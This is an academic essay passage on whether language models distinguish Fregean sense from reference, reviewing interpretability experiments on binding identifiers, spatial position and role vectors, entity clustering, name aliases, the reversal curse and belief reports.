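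Durt and colleagues give a plausible account of why language is so predictable, but they say less about how a model predicts it. One good way to predict sentences about Venus might be to represent Venus. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue against those who call models "stochastic parrots" that representing the world can be a way to predict the next word, even if training rewards only prediction.

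Husserl's account of perception can also help explain what models can do. Wiltsche and Archer, in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, describe someone walking around a car. At first the person simply has changing views of one thing. Then they notice a scratch, stop, and grasp the car as red, smooth and damaged. They have something to put into a sentence only after this step, and the sentence expresses a structure that was already there. Wiltsche and Archer think that AI continues what language, mathematics and code began, by letting such structures exist outside the people who produced them. This would explain why a model can help draft a philosophical argument yet have trouble with things that perception makes easy for a child.

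On their view, a model could learn from text alone the division into a thing and its properties that Husserl built into the noematic sense. It would learn this division without the changing views of a thing that led up to it. That makes it more plausible that a model's states have a structure like that of a noematic sense, but it is not enough to make those states about cars.

### What makes a state a representation

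Most philosophers who think that a model's states are about things rely on theories that explain representation in physical terms. Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main ones and argue that language models do well on each. They set aside theories that base representation on conscious experience, since it is hard to say whether an AI has any.

Informational theories require a state to carry information about what it represents, as smoke does about fire. For Dretske, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ only if, given suitable background conditions,

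$$P(p \mid s) = 1$$

Others require only that $s$ make $p$ more probable, which does not take contact with the thing itself. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Activations can likewise carry information about Venus through what people have written, and a successful probe is evidence that they do.

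Carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation, since a system may not use that information, as with the object counts in Huang and Chang's vision model. Fodor therefore required representations to affect what the system does, and to do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. A state representing rain, for example, should combine with other states roughly as a belief about rain would. Researchers can test for the effects by intervening on the state. Resemblance to reasoning comes in degrees, and Goldstein and Levinstein allow that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of these conditions to some degree.

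Structural theories compare a set of inner states to a map, whose parts are related to one another as the places are. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 small grids containing a single 1 and gave it a few examples of how to name the position. From examples that used only some of the compass directions, it could work out the others. It also managed the task when the experimenters rotated the whole scheme, so that the words no longer named their usual directions. This is good evidence of an orderly inner structure. It also shows a weakness of purely structural theories, because the same structure fits both the ordinary scheme and the rotated one. Something else must determine which direction a state is about. Millière and Buckner add that such correspondences are easy to find and matter only if the system's success depends on them.

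None of this yet explains how a state could be wrong. Suppose flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. In teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its function. If natural selection preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, it represents flies, and a bee that sets it off causes an error. Goldstein and Levinstein think training can fill the role of selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors. They see no reason why it should matter that the changes made in training, unlike those in evolution, are not random.

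What the training selects *for* matters more. Training a model to predict the next word favours states that track words, but it does not obviously give any state the function of tracking planets. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Mollo and Millière that later training on people's preferences can supply this function, because people prefer true answers. On that view, a model might represent Venus only after this later training, even if its activations had carried information about the planet all along.

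Millière and Buckner also describe a way to test for error, once a theory has settled what a state is supposed to represent. Suppose a model is given a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. A probe can check whether the activation encodes the subject as plural. If it does, and changing only that part of the activation produces the singular verb, the model probably got the verb wrong because it misrepresented the subject. A similar experiment could test whether a model that prints "Mars" represented the wrong planet or only chose the wrong word.

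These theories were built mainly to explain what a state is about. Frege's question was how it presents the thing, and information can't answer that. The evening star is above the horizon exactly when the morning star is, because they are one planet. So for any state $s$,

$$P(\text{the evening star is up} \mid s) = P(\text{the morning star is up} \mid s)$$

and a state that carries information about one carries the same information about the other. The effects of states and their relations to one another can differ where the information does not. If one state leads a model to expect talk of sunset and another leads it to expect talk of dawn, and both are about Venus, then a theory that counts those differences can credit the model with two ways of presenting one planet.

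## The case that models encode sense and reference separately

To credit a model with two ways of presenting Venus, we need evidence that one part of its activations corresponds to the planet and another to how the model presents it. At an August 2026 workshop on how people choose words for things they see, Paperno argues that existing experiments already come close to providing this evidence. Boleda and McNally (2026), in *Referring expression choice in grounded contexts*, give the example of one person whom a speaker might call "the tennis player", "the woman" or "the blond girl with the dark red outfit", three phrases with the same referent but different senses.

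Older programs for producing such phrases chose the sense in a separate step. The best-known algorithm, which Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter published in 1995, starts from an object, the referent, and goes through its properties in a fixed order. It keeps a property if that property rules out at least one other object in the scene, and it stops when only the intended object is left. The resulting list, perhaps "cup, red, on the table", is the sense, and a separate component turns it into a phrase. A language model has no component for choosing a sense, and Paperno asks whether researchers can still find the referent, the sense and the words in its activations.

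The words are the easiest to find in a model's activations. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers convert an activation from a middle layer into scores for every token, as if the last layer had produced it, and can often see words that the model has not yet written. When a model writes rhymed verse, its activations can specify the rhyme word before it writes the line that ends in that word. As evidence for senses, Paperno cites features that respond to one topic in many wordings, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Paperno's boldest claim, about reference, is that activations carry information about particular entities that appears in neither the input nor the output.

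### Who is in Paris?

A model that reads "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo" can't have learned these pairings in training, so it must store them in its activations. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach a common tag, or binding identifier, to the two members of a pair. The activation at each word is then roughly a sum:

$$h(\text{Alice}) = f(\text{Alice}) + b_1 \qquad h(\text{Paris}) = g(\text{Paris}) + b'_1$$
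$$h(\text{Bob}) = f(\text{Bob}) + b_2 \qquad h(\text{Tokyo}) = g(\text{Tokyo}) + b'_2$$

Here $f$ and $g$ encode the identity of the person or city, while $b_1$ and $b'_1$ are the forms that tag 1 takes on people and on cities. To answer a question about Alice, the model retrieves the city with her tag. If a researcher swaps the two cities' tags, Tokyo gets tag 1, and the model places Alice there.

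Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B, with short texts that might place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To swap the countries' tags, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the activation of the first country and subtracted it from that of the second. Accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to about zero, because the model now gave the other person's city. Swapping the tags on the two people had the same effect. When they swapped both sets of tags, each pair matched again and accuracy returned to 97%. This result is the most convincing, because two interventions that only damaged the activations would not cancel out. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

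The tags also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing would give 33%, tags taken from a task about fruit let the model answer 80% of the questions about capitals correctly. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model bound things differently.

Paperno compares the tags to the file cards in the linguist Irene Heim's theory of discourse, in which a listener opens a new card for each person a speaker introduces and writes on it whatever the speaker says about that person. The comparison is apt, but a card need not stand for a real person, since a reader also keeps one for Sherlock Holmes. Tags can also develop in a network that has never read a text about the world. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on an artificial task of matching entities with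 attributes. Whether tags appeared depended on how varied the training data were, and signs of them appeared even in networks without attention. A tag is therefore evidence that a network keeps its entries apart, but not that the entries refer to anything.

### Position, partner and pointer

Researchers after Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the tag encodes a pair's place in the list, such as first or second, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that this explanation is incomplete.

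They gave a model the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. In a separate run, the text was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question was about Ann. They then copied the activation at the last token of the Ann run into the Tim run. What the model answers depends on how that activation specifies the thing to retrieve:

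| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The item in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The item that goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The item "pie" itself | pie |

All three mechanisms contributed in each of the nine models tested. With twenty pairs in the text, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the model relied mainly on the other two mechanisms. In one model, a formula that combined all three matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

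In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same item. "The second thing on the list" and "the thing Ann loves" are two ways of singling out that item, so they are closer to Frege's senses than to a referent. But the item is part of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the reflexive signal into a text that didn't contain the word it pointed to, the signal retrieved nothing, whereas a pointer to an actual pie should work whether or not the word "pie" appears in the text.

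### Left or right?

The case study that Paperno relies on most, *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026), looks for something closer to a fact about an object. It studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and concentrates on LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral. These models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and each is built around an ordinary language model. Song and colleagues presented every scene in three ways: as an image, as a text description given to the whole model, and as the same description given to the language model alone.

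Suppose a scene has a red circle on the left and a blue square on the right, and the question is "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?" The circle is the target, which the model has to locate relative to the square, the anchor. (Song and colleagues call the anchor the "reference", which is unrelated to Frege's use of the word.) Song and colleagues made two changes, either of which alone reverses the correct answer. One swaps the objects' positions in the scene. The other swaps their roles in the question, which becomes "Is the blue square to the left or right of the red circle?"

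Let $x$ be −1 for an object on the left and +1 for an object on the right, and let $r$ be +1 if the circle is the target and −1 if it is the anchor. The correct answer is "left" when the following number is negative and "right" when it is positive:

$$s = r\,(x_{\text{circle}} - x_{\text{square}})$$

| | Position of the circle | Role of the circle | $s$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Left | Target | $(+1)(-1-1) = -2$ | Left |
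| Objects exchanged | Right | Target | $(+1)(1+1) = +2$ | Right |
| Question reversed | Left | Anchor | $(-1)(-1-1) = +2$ | Right |

Swapping the objects and reversing the question both change the output from "left" to "right", so the output can't show which change was made. The activations can, if the model represents position and role separately. At the words "red circle" in the question, swapping the objects should change the part of the activation that encodes position but not the part that encodes role. Reversing the question should change the role part but not the position part.

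The paired questions also expose models that only seem to understand the scenes. Song and colleagues tested ten vision-language models and the language models inside them. Some of those language models answered half the questions correctly by almost always saying "left" or "above", but never answered both questions in a pair correctly.

### Finding the two vectors

To isolate position, Song and colleagues took the activation $h_{i,o}$ at the mention of object $o$ in example $i$. They subtracted $\mu_o$, the average activation for all objects of that kind, such as red circles. They then averaged what remained over all the objects at one position $\pi$:

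$$\mathrm{ID}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h_{i,o} - \mu_o \;\big|\; o \text{ is at } \pi\,\big]$$

Subtracting removes what red circles have in common, and averaging removes most other differences, so the position identifier $\mathrm{ID}_{\text{left}}$ is what the activations of objects on the left share. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, had already found such identifiers at the names of objects in images. Song and colleagues found them for scenes described in text as well.

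To isolate role, they compared the activation at the mention of one object when it was the target and when it was the anchor. The target usually comes first in a question, so the difference could simply reflect word order. They therefore added a second wording, "Relative to the blue square, is the red circle on the left or right?", and averaged over both:

$$d_o = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{w=1}^{2}\big(h^{(w)}_{o,\text{target}} - h^{(w)}_{o,\text{anchor}}\big) \qquad d_{\text{role}} = \mathbb{E}[\,d_o\,]$$

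Here $w$ is the wording. In held-out scenes, the differences for individual objects pointed in nearly the same direction as the average difference, so the direction doesn't depend on which objects are in the scene.

### What happened when they changed the activations

Song and colleagues used activation patching to trace how information about the scene reaches the answer. They ran a model on the scene with the objects swapped, copied in activations from the original run, and counted how often the original answer came back. Copying the activations for the scene itself restored the answer in the early and middle layers. Copying those at the question's two object names restored it in the middle layers, and copying the one at the last token restored it in the late layers. With images, they had to copy the activations for the whole picture to restore nearly every answer. Copying only the regions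 around the two objects restored fewer.

When they reversed the question instead, copying the activations for the scene had no effect. The scene comes before the question, and each token in these models receives information only from earlier tokens, so the activations for the scene are identical in both runs and copying them could not have changed anything. The result is therefore no evidence that the models separate the scene from its description.

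The interventions on position gave the strongest result. Song and colleagues left the input unchanged and altered the activations at both object names, so that each object received the other's position:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\mathrm{ID}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{ID}_{\text{old}})$$

At the most effective layer, this reversed the model's preferred answer in the following percentages of cases:

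| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Text, whole model | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Text, language model alone | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

When only two answers are possible, almost any disturbance will reverse some of them. In a similar experiment by Kang and colleagues on eleven models, position identifiers reversed about 64% of answers, and random vectors reversed about 30%. Song and colleagues therefore also tried random vectors of the same length, identifiers computed from shuffled labels, and directions for the wrong axis, all of which had much weaker effects.

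The evidence about role is more modest. Song and colleagues subtracted the role direction from the target's activation and added it to the anchor's. This reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over the opposite one by more than random directions of the same length did, and a stronger intervention had a larger effect. But they report how far the preference fell, not how often the answer reversed, so we can't compare these results directly with those for position.

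They also pushed in the opposite direction, making the target's activation more target-like and the anchor's more anchor-like. With directions computed from artificial scenes, the models then answered more of the reversed pairs correctly in two collections of photographs. This held for every model and form of input, although some gains were tiny. The intervention also helped when the objects had changed places and the question had not. Pixtral, working from text descriptions of one of the collections, improved by 9.4 percentage points on those pairs and by 7.8 on the reversed ones. The model needs the roles to answer either kind of question, so an intervention on role does not affect only its handling of the description. A further experiment could change position and role together. If the formula for $s$ describes what the model computes, the original answer should come back, as it did when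 Feng and Steinhardt exchanged both sets of tags.

The study covers only left, right, above and below, in simple scenes with two or three objects and fixed wordings. For the patching experiments, Song and colleagues kept only pairs that the model answered correctly, so those results don't explain the models' errors. Position information is also less closely tied to objects than the identifiers suggest. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that most of it comes from the component that processes the image, which spreads it across the background as well as the objects. The language model also adds position information at the objects, but this has only a secondary influence on the answer.

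Paperno also notes that the vision-language models usually did better on text descriptions than the language models inside them. On the artificial scenes, Pixtral answered 90% correctly and its language model 76%. Paperno speculates that training on images improves a model's grasp of roles and positions even when there is no image. But that training may also have included more text about where things are. Qwen3-VL-8B also did slightly worse on the artificial scenes than its language model.

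### Is the position on the side of the referent?

Paperno assigns the position identifier to reference and the role direction to sense. Moving the objects changes the position but not the role, and changing the question does the reverse. One would expect this if the position is a fact about the referent and the role is a way of presenting the objects.

Paperno calls the position only a *property* of the referent, but even this ties it too closely to the circle. By design, $\mathrm{ID}_{\text{left}}$ contains only what objects on the left have in common, so it can't single out the circle. In Husserl's terms, "on the left" is one of the predicates in a noematic sense, part of how the model represents the circle. The binding identifiers are a better match for the determinable X, since they hold the predicates of one object together.

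The steering experiment supports this. When Song and colleagues exchanged the identifiers, the circle stayed where it was in the image, but the model answered as if it had moved. They had changed only how the model represented the circle's position. Strictly, the identifier changes when the *input* changes, rather than "when the world changes", as Paperno puts it. A false description that puts the circle on the right should produce the identifier for "right", wherever the circle is. Similarly, in the example of the hallucinated tree, the experience could have the same content whether or not there was a tree in the garden.

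### Is the role part of a sense?

The phrase "the red circle" presents the circle in the same way in both questions, as something red and round. Reversing the question changes the circle's role in it. So the role direction can't be the sense of the phrase, and at most it belongs to the sense of the whole question.

Even that is doubtful on Frege's own view. Frege held that "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" express one thought, although they have different grammatical subjects. "The circle is left of the square" and "The square is right of the circle" may well express one thought too, even though the target in one is the anchor in the other. Bice, in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, argues that Frege allowed one thought to be divided into component senses in several ways. If so, the choice of target might belong to one way of dividing the thought and not to the thought itself. A Fregean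 could reply that "left of" and "right of" have different senses, so the two sentences express different thoughts. But that difference would lie in the relation words, and the case study measures role at the names of the objects.

Being able to change two variables separately also doesn't show that they are sense and reference. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found one part of the activations that stores a colour and another that selects whether the model reads out the real colour or the one in the painting. The selecting part works in much the same way for paintings, beliefs and the past. Experimenters can change these two parts separately, but the parts are not the sense and the referent of "the cup".

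The best reply on Paperno's behalf is that a question presents a whole scene, and a scene too can have more than one mode of presentation. Linguists call the target and anchor "figure" and "ground", because a speaker who asks where the circle is puts it in the foreground. The objects and their positions are the same in both questions, and only their presentation differs. This is the pattern that led Frege to distinguish sense from reference. The separation was also not guaranteed in advance. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for separate mechanisms behind a model's choice of "he", "she" or "they" for a technician, one following the pronoun the text had used for the technician and the other following the stereotype about technicians. The parts of the activations they found for the two largely overlapped, even though the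 two ideas are easy to tell apart.

This reply makes the Fregean description reasonable, but it leaves out the puzzle about identity that opens Frege's *Sense and Reference*. In the case study, the circle is always "the red circle", so the model never has to work out that two descriptions refer to the same object. Song and colleagues have shown that a model represents an object's location separately from the object's role in a question, but whether the model has two senses for one object remains to be tested.

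### Which comes first?

Paperno proposes an experiment that does use two descriptions of one object. A model is given a scene with a red circle, a blue square and a third object, and has to continue the sentence "The blue square is to the right of". The correct continuation always refers to the red circle. If the third object isn't a circle, "the circle" is enough to identify the red one. If the third object is a circle of another colour, the model has to print "the red circle". The referent stays the same while the description changes. Before looking inside the model, the experimenter would have to check that the third object affects which phrase the model prints.

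The experiment would distinguish three hypotheses. The model might settle on the referent, then the sense and then the words, as Dale and Reiter's program did. It might instead produce a likely phrase, with the referent being whatever fits that phrase. Or the referent and description might emerge together. To find out when the referent is settled, Paperno would train a probe to recover which object's position the model is about to describe, and then patch activations between scenes with different third objects. To study the sense, Paperno would use the logit lens to follow the scores for "circle" and "red" after the word "the".

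The trained probe used for the referent can find information in whatever form the model stores it, whereas the logit lens used for the description finds information only once the model has converted it into scores for words. The referent could therefore seem to emerge before the description even if both emerged together. Training a probe for the description as well would make the comparison fairer.

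Paperno distinguishes words from senses, but the scores for "circle" and "red" also measure which word comes next. Running the experiment in French would help because "rouge" comes after "cercle", so the word after "le" is "cercle" in both descriptions. If a probe at "le" could predict whether the model would mention the colour, it would have detected a difference in the planned description that the next word could not explain.

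## Whether models represent an object or only its names

In Paperno's proposed experiment, the red circle is in the scene whichever description the model prints. Most of what people ask language models about, such as singers, rugby teams and planets, is not in any scene, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Frege's puzzle about identity still suggests a test, in which a researcher keeps the object the same and changes its name. If a model has one record of Venus that every name for Venus leads to, its answers shouldn't depend on which name the question uses. If it has a separate record for each name, it might give the right diameter for the evening star and the wrong one for the morning star.

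### Sorting activations by object

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) looks for records of objects by comparing activations in five models, using about 160,000 sentences that mention some 7,900 named people, places, teams and other things. A model processes a name without access to the words that follow, so Sakata and colleagues gave it each sentence twice in a row and recorded the activation at the last token of the name in the second copy.

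Names make the sorting difficult because different things can share a name and one thing can have several. "Georgia" is the name of both a country and an American state, while the rugby team called the "Māori All Blacks" is also called "New Zealand Maori Rugby".

For each object, Sakata and colleagues averaged its activations to find a centre, and then assigned every activation to the nearest centre. Purity is the share of the resulting cluster that comes from one object. Inverse purity is the share of an object's activations that end up in its own cluster. Suppose there are ten mentions of Joe Biden, and eight of them fall nearest to Biden's centre, along with four mentions of Barack Obama. Then for Biden

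$$\text{purity} = \tfrac{8}{12} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \tfrac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.8}{0.67 + 0.8} \approx 0.73$$

The combined score, $F_1$, is high only if both of the others are. Sakata and colleagues computed it for names of increasing difficulty and averaged the results. These are the scores at each model's best layer:

| | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
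|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Fixed word vectors, for comparison | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The two columns group the data differently, so a higher score on the left isn't evidence that ambiguous names are easier. The changes from layer to layer matter more. In Llama-2 7B, both scores start below 0.4 and rise above 0.8 within the first eight of 32 layers. After that, the score for ambiguous names stays about the same, while the score for varied names falls to 0.64 by the last layer.

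Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word in the later layers interferes with identifying the object. That doesn't explain why identification gets worse only when the names vary. Perhaps the later activations again depend more on the name. This would make the activations for the rugby team's two names less similar, but it would not make those for the two Georgias more similar, since they share a name at every layer.

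These scores depend on a step that used the correct answers. In thousands of dimensions, even random vectors score almost perfectly, because each one helps to determine the centre of its own group and has little in common with any other vector. To avoid this, Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which picks the directions that best separate labelled groups. Here, each activation was labelled with the object it belonged to. The reduction therefore works like a probe, and a high score doesn't show that the model itself groups its activations by object.

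Fixed word vectors, in the last row of the table, give a word the same numbers in every context, yet they scored 0.61 on varied names after the same reduction. Some of the models' success probably comes from resemblance between names, since many names for one thing share words, as "Emmys" and "Emmy Awards" nearly do. The models did worse when the names had little in common. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés", Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5.

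A further experiment tested whether a model can use the information. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 13B whether "X" referred to, say, San Diego or San Francisco, after replacing the activation at "X" with one from a sentence about one of the two cities. The wrong option was always a close neighbour of the right one. With activations from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model can use the information too, not just an outside probe. But both options were names, so an activation that stored only the words "San Diego" would also have pointed to the right one.

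### David Guetta and Jack Back

If a model had one record per object, it should give the same answer whichever name a question uses for that object. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) using Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Their dataset, RedirectQA, contains 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of names. Each pair produces two questions with the same answer, one using the Wikipedia article's title and the other using a different name for the same thing.

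All 13 models that Nishida and colleagues tested got some questions right under one name and wrong under the other. Differences in spelling, accents and punctuation caused the least trouble. Aliases and abbreviations caused more, and initials such as "NYT" were especially hard. Larger models were often more consistent. In a preliminary experiment with other questions, Pythia-12B was right under exactly one of the two names in 23.7% of pairs. When it was right under the article's title, it was wrong under the other name about 40% of the time.

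One of their examples resembles the story of Lois Lane. Jack Back is a pseudonym of the French DJ David Guetta. Pythia-12B outputs "DJ" when prompted for David Guetta's occupation but "actor" when prompted for Jack Back's. If names refer as Kripke described, both answers are about the same man, and "actor" is false.

Lois, who would also say different things about Superman and Clark Kent, has a definite way of thinking of him under each name. She knows Clark as the reporter she works with. Pythia's answer "actor" may just be a likely guess for any unfamiliar name. Pythia also answers "actor" for "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of the baseball player Stan Coveleski, and it is implausible that the misspelling presents Coveleski to the model as an actor. So "David Guetta" may have a sense for Pythia while "Jack Back" has none.

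Sometimes a model is more accurate when given a person's less official name. Pythia-12B answers that José García Castro plays baseball and that Pepillo II plays soccer. Both names refer to the same footballer, so only the second answer is right. This suggests that the model doesn't simply store facts under a person's main name and link nicknames to it. Whatever it has learned about this man's sport is easier to retrieve with the nickname.

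### One record per name or one per object?

To see how a model's accuracy depends on its training texts, Nishida and colleagues also counted how often those texts mention each thing under any name and how often they use each particular name for it. If the model kept one record per name, its accuracy on questions about "Jack Back" should depend only on how often the texts call David Guetta by that name. If it kept one record per object, equally easy to reach from every name, its accuracy should depend only on how often the texts mention him under any name.

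A thing's total includes the count for each of its names, so the two counts tend to rise together. To separate them, Nishida and colleagues computed partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count goes with accuracy after removing what the other count predicts. For Pythia-12B they found:

| Name in the question | Total mentions of the thing | Uses of that name |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the article | 0.148 | −0.009 |
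| Another name | 0.146 | 0.064 |

For the title, only the total matters, as it would with one record per object. For other names, both counts matter, which fits neither hypothesis. The model might have one record of Guetta that is easy to reach from "David Guetta" and hard to reach from "Jack Back", or it might have two records that overlap, perhaps because some texts mention both names. Either would explain the result, and we can't tell from the correlations which is right. The correlations are also small, so other factors must account for most of what makes a question easy or hard.

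### What the reversal curse showed

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on a fact stated in one direction often can't retrieve it in the other, a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model that learned the invented sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" could still be unable to say who directed the film. One possible reading is that models store strings of words and no facts about objects.

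Later work has narrowed that conclusion. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the usual summary, that models learn "A is B" but not "B is A", is misleading, because the failure isn't limited to sentences with "is". In an example from Wang and Sun's *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), a model learns that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone but can't name Mary Stone's husband. Tom and Mary are two people, so this isn't a failure to recognise one person under two names. Only facts like the one about Barrington, where a name and a description refer to the same person, resemble Frege's puzzle.

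Reversal failures seem to be caused mainly by the order of the words in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on facts in both orders answer forward and reverse questions almost equally well, and concludes that they understand how the inverse relations work. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that training only on forward facts leaves the weights needed to answer reverse questions at zero.

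Wang and Sun gave transformers a ready-made vector as a record of each person, instead of a name made of tokens. After training on facts about some people in both directions, the transformers could reverse new facts about others. With 100,000 people to learn from, the average of 1/rank for the correct answer was between 0.86 and 0.98, where 1 means the correct answer always came first. Transformers that work from names usually fail to reverse facts. Wang and Sun suggest that a model forms one representation of a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and another in its upper layers when it is about to print the name, and that nothing connects the two. They say a human reader easily connects the host of the 2024 Olympics with the centre of the French Revolution, since both are Paris.

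A model that can recall a fact in both directions may still not have a single record of it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which raised accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities from almost zero to 45% in one model and 86% in another. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never required a model to predict the celebrity's name. They then compared a model's activations just before it answered the forward and reverse questions. The two sets of activations were far apart, and in one model a probe could not distinguish the change from a fact to its reverse from the change to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

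This goes further than their measurements justify. The model is about to print a film title before the forward answer and a person's name before the reverse answer, so we should expect different activations at those two points even if both answers came from one record. Coda-Forno and colleagues also allow that the two might have a more complicated relation that their linear probe could not detect.

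### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Paperno counts as evidence for senses, is not tied to any one name or language, or even to words. One could therefore take it to represent the bridge itself, which seems to be the only thing that all the inputs it responds to have in common.

But the inputs also share a way of presenting the bridge. Almost every text and photograph presents it as the big red suspension bridge at San Francisco, and a feature that stood for that one general sense would respond to the same inputs. The feature's response to translations doesn't decide between the two views, because a Fregean expects a phrase and its translation to share a sense. Its response to pictures doesn't either, because on Føllesdal's reading of Husserl, a glance at something can have the same sense as a remark about it. Steering with the feature changes what the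 model says about itself, but this could happen on either view.

To tell them apart, a researcher would need texts that involve only the object or only the general sense. The phrase "the suspension bridge with the world's longest span in 1937" refers to the Golden Gate Bridge without mentioning its colour or its city. If the model can work out which bridge this is, a feature for the object should activate, while a feature for the general sense might not. A researcher could also describe an exact copy of the bridge in another country, without mentioning the original. In that case, a feature for the general sense should activate and a feature for the object should not.

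Husserl's account suggests another test. In a story, engineers paint the Golden Gate Bridge blue, turn it into a hotel and move it to Nevada. By the end, almost nothing in the familiar description is true of the bridge, but the story is still about the same bridge. If the feature kept responding where the bridge was called only "it", the feature would behave like the determinable X, which stays the same while a thing's properties change. If the response faded as the description stopped fitting, the feature would be closer to a bundle of predicates.

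### Reports of what someone believes

Sense should matter most in referentially opaque contexts such as "Lois believes that ...". Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, proved that opacity has consequences for what a language is like. They call a language strongly transparent if every expression in it means the same thing in every context. Let $D(e)$ be the meaning of an expression $e$, and suppose that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" both simply mean the man, then $D(\text{Superman}) = D(\text{Clark Kent})$, and so

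$$f\big(D(\text{Lois believes}),\, D(\text{Superman}),\, D(\text{is a hero})\big) = f\big(D(\text{Lois believes}),\, D(\text{Clark Kent}),\, D(\text{is a hero})\big)$$

where $f$ is the rule that combines the parts. The two sentences would then have to mean the same. Since they don't, a language with opaque contexts can't be strongly transparent. Frege's own answer to the Lois Lane puzzle gives up the same assumption.

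Earlier work had proved that a learner can in principle work out which expressions are equivalent in any strongly transparent language. The theorem shows that this proof doesn't cover English. Models might still learn how opaque contexts work, so Wu and colleagues tested two models of the time, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large. They used pairs of sentences such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space", which can differ in truth if she doesn't know that Gagarin went first. In other pairs, such as "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos", swapping the expressions doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

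A probe distinguished the two kinds of pair perfectly, but it could do so just by detecting the verb "wants". Wu and colleagues then put both clauses into every sentence and changed the name in only one of them, so the probe had to detect whether the change came after "wants" or after "speaks". Its accuracy dropped to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

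This result can't easily be explained by the model not knowing which names and descriptions refer to the same thing, because Wu and colleagues used only those it could match. But the probe received a single vector for each sentence and may have missed information stored at particular words. The labels are also correct only if swapping names in a belief report can change whether it is true, which some philosophers deny. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so we can infer little from the result about models today.

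### Anna's blue cup

More capable models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. In a related task, the models had to infer a person's belief from what that person had seen. The models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable, while those with 7 billion succeeded.

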